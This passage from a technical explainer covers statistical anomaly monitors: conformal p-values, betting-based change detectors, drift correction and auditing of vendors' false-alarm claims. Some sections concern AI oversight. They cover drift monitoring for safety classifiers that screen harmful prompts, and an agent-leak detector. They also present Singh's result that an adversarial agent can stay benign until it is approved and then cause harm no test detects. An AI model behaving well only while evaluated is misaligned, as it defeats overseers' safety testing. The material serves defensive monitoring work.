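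The third approach, proposed by Shaer and colleagues, applies a penalty to every bet to cover possible error in the calibration set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) improved it. The guarantee holds for the particular calibration set in use, unless that set is too unrepresentative, which has a small probability δ. With 999 calibration items and δ = 5%, a simple version of the penalty prevents the monitor from detecting any change that moves the average rank by less than about 4.3 percentage points. On the image stream, the original method needed 3,757 images to detect the change with 30 calibration images, but 94 with 50.

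When a monitor makes no assumption about the distribution of scores, a fixed calibration set limits its chance of detecting a change, however long the stream, because the set contains limited information about normal scores. Kuang and Xia calculate this limit for normally distributed scores. If the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation and α is 5%, the chance of ever detecting the shift is at most 26% with 100 calibration items and 94% with 1,000.

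### Checking a robot's safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bet that needs neither p-values nor a calibration set. A barrier certificate is a function B of a robot's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase in expectation from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B. But a B fitted to data may stop meeting the last condition when the robot's surroundings change.

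The monitor multiplies its wealth at each step by

1 + λ(B_new − B_old),

where it chooses λ between 0 and 1/B_old before seeing the new state. If the certificate is valid, the expected change in B is at most zero, so the expected factor is at most 1. The steps may depend on each other in any way, since the condition on B already takes the current state into account. An alarm means that the certificate has lost its support. It does not predict that the robot is about to become unsafe.

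The alarm unit here is an episode, because the monitor resets its wealth to 1 at the start of each one. With α = 5%, a robot with a valid certificate could average up to five false alarms per 100 episodes. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 100 episodes to 5%, the operator could use α/100 in each, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000. Using α/2^r in episode r covers any number of episodes, but the threshold reaches 20,480 by the tenth.

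Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change during an episode. If it starts above 1/α and falls to that level by the end, the false-alarm bound still holds. Starting below 1/α can catch early problems sooner but weakens the guarantee. In one setting they test, the threshold starts at about 37% of 1/α, which raises the false-alarm bound to about 2.7 times α.

### Monitors that run indefinitely

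A single betting process works poorly over a long stream. Although the factor 0.5/√p averages 1 on normal items, it is below 1 three times out of four, and the wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per item. After 10,000 normal items, it would take about 1,200 p-values of 0.01 in a row for the wealth to reach 100, compared with three at the start of the stream.

Operators of permanent monitors may also prefer to limit how often false alarms occur, since they can accept one every few weeks. The usual measure is the average run length, the expected number of items before the first false alarm if nothing ever changes. In the running example, an average run length of 300,000 means the first false alarm comes after 30 days on average.

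Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo developed a general way to guarantee this in *E-detectors* (2022). Their idea is to start a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step and add up the wealth of all the bettors. If they all use the bet above, the total follows

D_t = (D_{t−1} + 1) × 0.5/√p_t, with D_0 = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when D_t reaches A. More generally, an e-detector is any nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps so far, if nothing has changed.

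Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, state two guarantees that follow from this definition:

1. The average run length is at least A. Each step adds one unit of money to a fair game, so the expected total at the time of the alarm is at most the expected number of steps. The total at an alarm is at least A, so the expected number of steps must be at least A too.
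2. The chance of a false alarm by step m is at most m/A. Stop the game at the alarm or at step m, whichever comes first. The expected total is then at most m, and an alarm contributes at least A to it.

With A = 300,000, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is therefore at most 10,000/300,000, or about 3.3%. An average run length of 300,000 would not ensure this by itself, because a monitor could have that average by raising its first false alarm immediately half the time and after 600,000 items otherwise.

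Saha and Ramdas also describe a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The bettors share a total starting wealth of 1, and those who start later get less. Saha and Ramdas suggest giving a bettor who starts at step s a share proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²). The table compares how many consecutive p-values of 0.01 each method needs to raise an alarm.

| Method | Guarantee if nothing changes | Needed at the start | Needed after 10,000 normal items |
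|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor, alarm at 100 | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | 3 | About 1,200 |
| Shared starting wealth, alarm at 100 | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | 4 | At most 12 |
| E-detector, alarm at 300,000 | First false alarm after at least 300,000 items on average | 8 | At most 8 |

The e-detector responds equally fast however late the change comes, because its total never falls below zero and it receives new money at every step. When the starting wealth is divided among bettors, the delay grows slowly with the time of the change. Liu and colleagues prove that for any method that bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of that time. Their method also divides the starting wealth among bettors. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal items, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier betting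 monitors.

An e-detector's guarantees, like a single bettor's, depend on fair bets, so they can also fail with p-values from one fixed calibration set. With online p-values, an operator can set the threshold by simulation instead of using A. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) recommends simulation for a related method that tracks only the most successful bettor's wealth instead of the total. After each alarm, the operator can investigate and restart the detector from zero.

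## When deployment data drift away from the calibration data

A conformal p-value ranks a new item against normal items collected earlier. If normal items later start to score higher, more of them pass the threshold and the false-positive rate rises above its bound. A larger calibration set does not help, because it only describes the old data more precisely.

### How a small drift multiplies false alarms

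Suppose the scores of normal items follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.001 puts the cutoff at 3.09. If the mean then rises by half a standard deviation, the cutoff is only 2.59 above the new mean, and 0.48% of normal items exceed it instead of 0.1%. In the running example, false alarms rise from 10 a day to 48. With six true alarms a day, the share of alarms that are false rises from 62% to 89%. The old and new scores still overlap heavily, and a new normal item outscores an old one only 64% of the time.

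| Threshold | FPR if the mean rises by 0.5 | Increase | FPR if the spread grows by 20% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.6% | 2.5 times | 8.5% | 1.7 times |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 3.4 times | 2.6% | 2.6 times |
| 0.001 | 0.48% | 4.8 times | 0.50% | 5.0 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.064% | 6.4 times | 0.097% | 9.7 times |

When drift increases the false-alarm rate, the relative increase is larger at lower p-value thresholds. A wider spread of scores also increases the rate without changing the average score, so an operator who tracks only the average would miss the change. Rules such as LORD++ add to the problem because each extra false alarm raises later thresholds, which makes further false alarms more likely.

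If the anomalies change instead, the false-positive bound still holds because it concerns only normal items. Suppose that, in the earlier model with normally distributed scores for both normal items and anomalies, the anomalies' scores fall by half a standard deviation of the normal items' scores. Power at a threshold of 0.001 then drops from 60% to 45%. The false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, but the share of alarms that are false rises to 69% because the monitor detects fewer anomalies.

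### Weighting calibration items by density ratios

Sometimes the mix of normal items changes while each kind of item scores as before. A service may gain mobile users, for example, whose normal requests have always scored higher than desktop requests. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), which is to give more weight to the kinds of calibration item that have become more common. For an item with features x, the weight is the density ratio

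w(x) = density of x among normal items now / density of x among calibration items.

For a new item with score s and weight w, the weighted p-value is

p = (w + total weight of calibration items scoring at least s) / (w + total weight of all calibration items).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary formula. The proof changes only in that each of the n + 1 items in the pool now has a chance of being the new one proportional to its weight. The items with p-values of at most u make up at most a share u of the total weight, so the new item is one of them with probability at most u.

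The weights should depend only on features that can change without making an item abnormal, such as the device or the time of day. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) describes this setting, where some features may shift and an outlier is an item that looks wrong given those features. If the weights used every feature, a new kind of attack would look like a kind of item that had become more common, so it would get a large weight, which would raise its own p-value.

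Even with the right features, weighting cannot correct for items unlike anything in the calibration set, or for a change in what counts as normal given the features, as Hennhöfer and colleagues point out. Weighting restored control of the false discovery rate in their demonstration, which used an artificial covariate shift. But operators usually have to estimate the density ratios, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

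Even with correct weights, validity for one item does not bound the FDR. Jin and Candès prove that weighted p-values can lose the positive dependence that justifies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Their replacement, weighted conformalized selection, restores the bound but needs the whole batch. For a stream, the e-values used by e-LOND can take weights too. If scores are positive and the weights are correct,

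e = (w + sum of all wᵢ) × s / (w s + sum of all wᵢ sᵢ)

has a mean of exactly 1 for a normal item, by the same argument as for the p-value. e-LOND then bounds the FDR under any dependence, with the loss of power described earlier.

### Coarse p-values or noisy ones

Weighting raises the smallest possible p-value for items that have become more common. Suppose mobile requests made up 10% of 1,000 calibration items and now make up half of normal traffic. Each mobile item has a weight of 5 and each desktop item 5/9, so the calibration weights total 1,000. A new mobile request cannot get a p-value below 5/1,005, or about 0.005, so it cannot trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.001. Randomising the p-value removes this minimum, but a mobile request that outscores the whole calibration set would trigger an alarm only one time in five.

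Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, examined this trade-off on nine small and medium-sized data sets. They link both problems to the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²),

which falls when a few items hold most of the weight. They also tested a weighted version of the smooth-curve method described earlier, whose p-values are valid only in the limit of large calibration sets. The table shows the average power on six of the data sets, with a target FDR of 10%.

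| Data set | Normal items | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, randomised | Weighted, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 42% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| Breast Cancer | 222 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 5% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The zeros occur because the smallest possible unweighted p-value is too large for a few anomalies to trigger an alarm. On WBC, that minimum is 1/107 and each batch has 56 items, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could raise an alarm only if at least six items in the same batch reached the minimum. A batch contained only about three anomalies.

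The smoothed method kept the average FDR below 10% on every data set except Satellite, where it was 11.2%. However, the researchers split each data set at random, so its normal items did not drift. The results therefore show the drawbacks of weighting when it isn't needed, but give little evidence about how well any of these methods would correct for a real shift.

### Giving recent items more weight

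Density ratios require a model of how the traffic has changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead fix the weights in advance and bound the damage if the data are not exchangeable. Each calibration item gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the new item gets a weight of 1. If the items are independent, a normal item triggers an alarm with probability at most

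α + 2 (w₁d₁ + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w₁ + … + w_n).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distributions of calibration item i and the new item. This is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For dependent items, a similar bound uses how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the new item and item i are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, all these terms are zero and the ordinary guarantee holds for any fixed weights.

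The bound is weak at low thresholds because the extra term is added to α. For example, a drift of half a standard deviation gives a distance of about 0.20. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.001, the bound on the false-positive rate is then about 40%, but the actual rate is 0.48%.

An operator who expects gradual drift can multiply each item's weight by ρ, a number below 1, whenever a new item arrives. If the distance grows by at most ε per item, the extra term is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If the data changed abruptly k items ago and have been stable since, the extra term is at most ρᵏ. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old data faster, but no p-value can be below 1 − ρ, so a threshold of 0.001 requires ρ to be at least 0.999.

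With ρ = 0.9999, the memory is 10,000 items, or one day in the running example. Suppose normal scores rise by 0.01 standard deviations a day and the threshold is 0.001. The bound on the false-positive rate is then about 0.9%, nine times the target, but the drift would raise the actual rate only from 0.1% to about 0.103%. With a fixed calibration set, the rate would reach 0.48% after 50 days. After an abrupt change, the extra term in the bound would take about a week to fall to 0.001.

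Barber and colleagues also tested recency weights on 3,444 readings from the Australian electricity market. Their prediction intervals were meant to miss the true value 10% of the time. The actual rate was 14.8% without weights and 11.0% with a decay factor of ρ = 0.99. With that decay factor, p-values cannot fall below 0.01, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the low thresholds most monitors need.

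### Learning the weights from forecast errors

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, propose W₁-ACAS, a monitor that learns how to weight past forecast errors. A time-series foundation model, which is a forecaster pretrained on many other signals, predicts each reading from 1 to 15 steps ahead, and the size of each error is an anomaly score. The monitor ranks each error among the weighted past errors to get a p-value, then takes the median of the 15 p-values. After every ten readings, it adjusts the weights to make the recent p-values more uniform. In a repeating signal, the learned weights can favour errors from the same part of the cycle, which weights based only on recency cannot do.

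On seven groups of benchmark data, the method had an average false-positive rate of 7.7% with the forecaster Chronos, compared with 11.1% for unweighted conformal p-values and 12.3% for a normal distribution fitted to the errors. Two other forecasters gave similar results. However, the researchers used the labels to pick the threshold with the best detection score for each method, so the figures do not show whether an operator could set a rate in advance and keep to it. In the running example, a rate of 7.7% would mean about 770 false alarms a day.

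Martinez Gil and colleagues state that the method preserves the guarantees of weighted conformal prediction, but the bound above requires fixed weights, and their weights depend on past scores. The median p-value also needs a correction. If the median of 15 valid p-values is at most u, then at least eight of them are at most u, which can happen with probability up to 15u/8, almost twice the stated level u.

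### When recalibration hides a fault

Recalibrating on recent data works only if the recent data are normal. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their monitor detects the start of an anomalous stretch but then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which they consider useful because it reduces the number of alarms. That may suit a team already working on the problem, but if nobody acted on the first alarm, the fault continues with few further alarms. Training the p-values to be uniform encourages this adaptation, because about 1% of readings should then have p-values below 0.01 whether the machine is healthy or broken.

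A slow fault may never cause a noticeable rise in alarms if the monitor keeps recalibrating on recent data. Suppose a worn bearing raises every score by 0.01 standard deviations a day. A monitor that recalibrates each day on the previous day's scores keeps flagging about 0.1% of readings. With its original calibration set, it would flag 1.8% after 100 days and 46% after 300. The harmless drift in the recency example produced the same scores as this fault, so no method can distinguish the two from scores alone, and someone has to find out why the scores moved.

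It therefore makes sense to keep the original calibration set and calculate a second p-value from it. If the two p-values disagree increasingly often, or a change detector like those in the previous section raises an alarm, a person should investigate before the monitor recalibrates again. The operator can also leave a gap of, say, a week between the calibration data and the present, which gives people time to remove faults from the data. If the data drift by 0.01 standard deviations a day, a week's gap raises the false-positive rate by about a quarter. Automatically deleting every flagged item is no substitute, because it steadily raises the false-positive rate, as in the earlier example.

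### Changing inputs to safety classifiers

Leong tested whether a monitor could detect changes in the scores of classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. The experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of changed prompts, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. In each run, the classifier scored a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrases of harmful requests. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

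In 86.8% of cells, the first alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered none. Leong calls this control-validated detection. With the shorter window, these detections took 39.7 prompts on average. Every changed stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the remaining cells failed only because of false alarms. On the unchanged streams, 2.0% to 9.5% of runs had a false alarm, depending on the classifier. These rates may be optimistic because the unchanged streams shared prompts with the data used to set the thresholds.

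The changed prompts were mostly harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless. Leong therefore cautions that the experiment measured detection of a constructed change in scores, not detection of lost accuracy. For an anomaly monitor, an influx of harmful prompts mainly changes the anomalies, so the false-positive bound still holds.

In another of Leong's tests, the normal items did drift. When harmless traffic came from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, the change detector's false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

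Leong also used density-ratio weights to repair the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm. A prediction set contains the plausible labels for a prompt, and it was meant to include the true label 90% of the time. Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression to distinguish 300 calibration prompts from changed ones, using the classifiers' internal representations, which have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

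For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly and gave every calibration prompt the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the adaptation had almost no effect. No error message appeared, and the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, normally a good sign.

In an anomaly monitor, the same failure could prevent all alarms. A new item that looked nothing like the calibration set would get the maximum weight of 10, and the 300 calibration items would have a combined weight of 30. The new item's p-value could then be no lower than 10/40, or 0.25.

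The regression can fail this way because, with more dimensions than examples, it can separate almost any two groups. Leong checked this for one classifier by randomly splitting harmless prompts from a single source into two groups. The regression was 94% accurate at separating the groups on the prompts it was fitted to, but barely better than chance on other prompts.

Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, fixed the collapse for two classifiers on one kind of change when it reduced the representations to 32 dimensions. The share of prediction sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the share collapsed again for both. It is hard to know how much of this gain would carry over to ordinary drift, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the changed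 prompts all harmful, which violates the covariate-shift assumption. Leong also did not measure whether the prediction sets had grown larger.

An operator who estimates weights should test how well the regression distinguishes calibration items from deployment items, using held-out items. If it performs at chance level, it has detected no shift to correct. If it is almost always right, the two sets of items barely overlap, and the operator needs new calibration data instead of weights.

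### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker's items are anomalies, so they do not in themselves violate a bound on false alarms for normal items, but they can undermine the corrections for drift. Density-ratio weighting relies on traffic having a stable distribution that overlaps with the calibration data, but attackers can change their inputs in response to the monitor's decisions. Recency weights help when change is gradual, and an attacker has no reason to change gradually. If the monitor recalibrates on unchecked traffic, an attacker who supplies much of it also influences the threshold for everyone else. Feedback-driven thresholds still bound false alarms but do not guarantee that the monitor will detect anomalies.

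Good results in testing do not guarantee detection later either. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves this for safety tests that end in approval of an AI agent or robot. The theorem assumes that the adversary can see when the system is approved, that approval is permanent, and that nobody inspects the system afterwards. Let S₀ be the trial at which an unattacked system would gain approval, and v the chance of a harmful event per trial once the adversary acts. Over n trials, the adversary can cause an expected number of harmful events after approval equal to

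v × E[max(n − S₀, 0)].

The adversary does nothing until approval, so the evaluator's observations have exactly the same distribution as for an unattacked system. No test can distinguish the two, even if it adapts to the results or uses random checks.

Testing for longer before approval does not solve the problem. Suppose approval permits H further trials without inspection, and an unattacked system gains approval with probability at least 1 − γ. If harmful events occur at a rate p without an attack, the adversary can cause at least

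H (v − p)(1 − γ)

additional events on average. With H = 1,000, v = 50%, p = 2% and γ = 5%, that is 456 additional events. A stricter test cannot lower this figure unless it also rejects more unattacked systems. The same reasoning applies to a monitor whose detection rate a team measures once, at launch.

Continued observation makes a better guarantee possible. Singh shows that if approval can be permanently revoked on later evidence, a betting monitor can limit how far the number of harmful events exceeds the number expected at a chosen reference rate. On every sequence of n trials, this excess grows no faster than about √n, up to logarithmic factors, so the excess per trial shrinks towards zero.

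Singh tested such a monitor against an adversary that could see the monitor's rule and current value. Security violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, although revocation also reduced the number of tasks the agents carried out. The guarantee requires trustworthy records of which trials ended in a harmful event, so a monitor that receives only anomaly scores cannot provide it.

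## Testing a claimed false-alarm bound

Drift, dependence and careless calibration can all break a false-alarm bound without producing an error message, so an operator also has to measure false alarms, first on stored normal data and then on live alarms.

### Replaying normal data before launch

The operator can start by replaying held-out normal items through the complete monitor in the order they arrived. For example, the monitor could calibrate on four weeks of data and run on the fifth, then repeat with both periods one week later. Shuffling the items first would hide any drift, because it makes old and new items exchangeable. But a shuffled replay is still useful for comparison. If it meets the target and the time-ordered one does not, the normal data probably change over time.

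The realised FPR varies from one calibration set to the next, so a single run, like the Shuttle demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues, is weak evidence about a calibration method. The operator should repeat the replay over many splits and report the mean and spread of the FPR and the share of splits in which it exceeds the target, as Kumar and colleagues did for CURA.

According to a formula that Song and colleagues derive, the calibration set causes about three quarters of the variance in the measured FPR when there are 999 calibration items, 3,000 test items and a threshold of 0.001. The last replay should therefore use the exact calibration set that will go live.

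The replay also shows whether the p-values of normal items are close to uniform. Standard uniformity tests are misleading here because they assume independent p-values. With 1,000 calibration items, the share of normal p-values below 0.5 typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points, however many items the operator tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a million items would reject uniformity over a gap of 0.14 points, so nearly every correct monitor would fail it. The operator can instead draw random numbers to stand in for the calibration and test scores, compute the p-values, and repeat this many times. The real p-values should deviate from uniformity no more than most of the simulated ones do.

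Nobody should adjust the monitor after seeing the test results. Gao stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the thresholds before the test, ran the test once and kept failed runs in the data. Gao also broke the results down by type of task. One monitor flagged 2.7% of normal cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack. Both figures come from the same two false alarms, which are reason enough to collect more Slack cases but too few for a reliable estimate.

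### How many normal items the replay needs

Suppose the operator wants to show that the FPR is below 0.1%. If it were 0.1% or higher, the probability of no alarms in n independent normal items would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. Observing no alarms in about 3,000 independent normal items therefore supports an FPR below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

A monitor with an FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, fails this test 78% of the time because it raises at least one alarm in 3,000 items. With 30,000 items the operator can allow up to 20 alarms at the same confidence, and the same monitor passes 92% of the time. If the FPR is exactly 0.1%, no amount of data will show that it is lower, so the operator has to set a stricter threshold or claim a looser limit.

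The calculation fails if false alarms come in clusters. Suppose they always arrive in groups of five. A monitor with an FPR of 0.1% then starts a group once every 5,000 items on average, so it has a 55% chance of raising no alarms in 3,000 items. The test would need about 15,000 items. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of leaks by AI agents, with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one, but only 59% did, which indicates clustering. If an alarm halts the whole episode, the operator should count episodes instead of calls.

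### Auditing alarms and unflagged items

After launch, a person can label a random sample of alarms to estimate the share that are false. If 10 of 100 are false, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. A sample of 100 supports the claim that at most 10% of alarms are false if 4 or fewer are false, and refutes it if 16 or more are. A count from 5 to 15 is inconclusive, and a larger sample is needed.

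Reviewers can miss false alarms, so they need to check more alarms to support a given limit. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many transcripts a reviewer must check without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. A perfect reviewer would need 59. The paper sets the minimum at about 75 for people, assuming that they catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 for AI scanners that catch half. By the same calculation, a reviewer who recognises 80% of false alarms must check 36 alarms without finding a false one to support a 10% limit, compared with 29 for a perfect reviewer.

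Reviewers may also trust the monitor too much. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion-detection research, mixed alerts with harmless events and hid the detector's scores from the language models that served as raters. An operator can do the same with human reviewers.

Labeling only the alarms cannot show how many anomalies the monitor missed. For example, a monitor could raise the same 16 alarms, 6 of them true, on two streams, one with no other anomalies and one with 1,000 more. The alarm labels would be identical, but power would be 100% on the first stream and 0.6% on the second.

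To estimate power, someone has to label unflagged items, and this takes many labels when anomalies are rare. In the running example with a threshold of 0.001, the monitor catches six anomalies a day and misses four among nearly 10,000 unflagged items. If the operator labels 3,000 random unflagged items and finds no anomaly, the monitor could still be missing up to 10 a day, so the operator can claim only that power is at least 38%.

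Labelling items that narrowly escaped an alarm finds missed anomalies with fewer labels than random sampling. In the example, power is 80% at a threshold of 0.01, so about two of the four anomalies missed each day have p-values between 0.001 and 0.01. Only about 90 normal items a day fall in that range. Labelling the whole range for ten days takes about 920 labels and finds about 20 missed anomalies, whereas labelling 920 random items would probably find none. Counting these 20 misses limits power to at most about 75%. Setting a lower limit on power still requires labelling a random sample of the other items.

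In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine both kinds of sampling. They divide items into groups, sample suspicious items more often within each group, and weight each label to correct for the uneven sampling. Every item must have some chance of selection. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, their estimate from 100 labels had about a ninth of the mean squared error of an estimate from random sampling. The gain was much smaller on some other data sets.

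If an auditor samples 100 alarms and 100 unflagged items, the unweighted totals are misleading because the auditor chose the equal split. The correct weights come from the log, which records how many items the monitor flagged and how many it did not.

### Repeated looks and thresholds chosen afterwards

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks after every few labels and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to get one by luck. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the error rates for clinical trials that repeat a test at the 5% level as patients accumulate. The chance of at least one false positive is 14% after five tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

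Betting solves this problem for audits, as it does for monitors. To test whether the false share is below 10%, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and draws alarms at random from the log, with replacement. Each true alarm multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each false one by 0.55. If at least 10% of alarms are false, the average factor is at most 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every label, and stop and conclude that the false share is below 10% once it reaches 20. This takes 62 labels if every alarm is true, and typically about 130 if 4% are false.

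More elaborate bets give a confidence sequence for the error rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) used one to audit 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. The method predicts which labels are likely to be wrong and samples uncertain groups more often. It needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allowed repeated looks. Poor predictions widen the range but do not invalidate it. The method also works for estimating power.

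Choosing the alarm threshold after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% target, gets only two alarms and raises the target to 10%. The FDR guarantee no longer applies, because it assumed a target fixed in advance. In May 2026 Song and colleagues published bounds on the FDP that allow such choices. For a batch of m items, let R(t) be the number with p-values of at most t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

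FDP(t) ≤ m G(t) / max(R(t), 1) for every threshold t at once.

For each threshold t, G(t) is an upper bound on the share of p-values at or below t when all items are normal. It comes from simulating p-values that share a calibration set, as in the uniformity check, and depends only on the numbers of calibration and test items, δ and the chosen shape of the bound. The bound holds at every threshold, including whichever one the analyst picks.

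Song and colleagues tested the new bound on a drug-screening task in which an analyst kept raising the target false discovery rate until the procedure selected at least 5% of candidates. The final target was below the true false discovery proportion, while the bound stayed above it. In a separate check at 90% confidence, the bound held at all thresholds in 92 of 100 runs. The bound requires exchangeable data and a complete batch, and it can be loose at any single threshold.

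The bound is also uninformative when there are few true alarms. In one day of the running example with 9,999 calibration items, the monitor raises about 16 alarms at a threshold of 0.001. Even a 90% bound for that threshold alone is 16 false alarms, so it doesn't rule out that every alarm is false. Refinements by Song and colleagues could lower this bound slightly. With 670 true alarms, 16 false ones would be about 2% of the total.

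For streams, Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, give a bound that needs no labels. With 95% probability, the number of false alarms at every time t is at most

c × (a + α₁ + … + α_t), where c = ln 20 / [a ln(1 + ln 20 / a)].

The operator chooses the positive number a in advance. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) recommends such bounds as a diagnostic because they apply to any online rule. Over 30 days of the running example, the thresholds add up to 300 and the monitor raises about 480 alarms. With a = 20, the bound on the number of false alarms is 343, or 71% of the alarms raised. The p-values must be conditionally valid, so a monitor that reuses one calibration set first needs the correction for an unlucky set.

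*Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) improves on this bound by counting true alarms. The method multiplies e-values. Whenever the product reaches 20, the method adds one to the count of confirmed anomalies and removes the largest e-value from the product. With e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14, none of which reaches 20 alone, it confirms at 95% confidence that at least two of the five items are anomalies, but it does not identify which ones.

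### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms for weeks | The threshold is below the smallest possible p-value, alpha-death has lowered it, or anomalies in the calibration set have raised the score cutoff | Compare the threshold with 1/(n + 1), then submit a test item with an extreme score |
| Bursts of false alarms | Normal traffic has changed, one event affects many neighbouring items, or alarms from an earlier fault have loosened the threshold | Plot the threshold and the scores around each burst |
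| Too many small p-values on normal data | The calibration set contains training data, lacks high-scoring normal items that someone removed, or is out of date | Recalibrate on recent, checked items that the model has never seen |
| Too many large p-values on normal data | Many scores tie, the calibration set contains anomalies, or live traffic is more ordinary than the calibration data | Count distinct scores and review the highest calibration items |
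| Good discounted FDR, but mostly false alarms | The memory is shorter than the usual gap between alarms, or η is large | Divide a month's false alarms by all its alarms |

For a detector that raises no alarms, *Where the Numbers Come From* leaves precision undefined, which is safer than reporting it as perfect.

### Auditing a vendor's claim

Suppose a vendor claims that at most 10% of its monitor's alarms are false. The monitor reads the stream of the running example, and its log for 30 days contains 480 alarms. The auditor should ask the vendor five questions:

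1. **Which quantity is at most 10%?** The vendor answers that it is the smoothed, decaying FDR, with δ = 0.99 and η = 1.
2. **What counts as a normal item, and what counts as one alarm?** Here each item counts separately.
3. **Where did the calibration set come from?** It contains 999 normal items from before launch, none of them used in training.
4. **What does the proof assume?** It assumes independent p-values, but the monitor reuses one calibration set.
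5. **Who chose the settings and the reporting period, and when?** The vendor fixed both in advance.

The auditor can then test the claim in four steps:

1. **Calculate the expected false alarms.** The settings imply a minimum threshold of 0.001, or about 10 false alarms a day. For these to be at most 10% of alarms, the monitor would need at least 90 true ones a day. The log shows 16 alarms a day in total, so about 62% are probably false.
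2. **Replay normal items.** With only 999 calibration items, the actual FPR could easily be twice the threshold. Suppose a replay of 30,000 independent normal items produces 33 alarms. The FPR is then between about 0.08% and 0.15%.
3. **Label alarms.** The auditor decides in advance to label ten random alarms, and six are false. If the true share were 10%, this would happen about once in 6,800 audits, so ten labels are enough to reject the claim. A further sample of 100, with 61 false, puts the share between about 51% and 71%.
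4. **Label unflagged items.** Ten days of near misses contain 20 anomalies, compared with 60 true alarms in the same period. A random sample of 3,000 other unflagged items contains none, which still allows about 10 more misses a day. Power is therefore roughly between 33% and 75%.

The vendor's claim about alarms is wrong, although the smoothed FDR may well be below 10%, since the calculation for these settings gave about 6%. The vendor could instead state that the monitor flags about one normal item in 1,000 and that more than half of its alarms on this stream are false.
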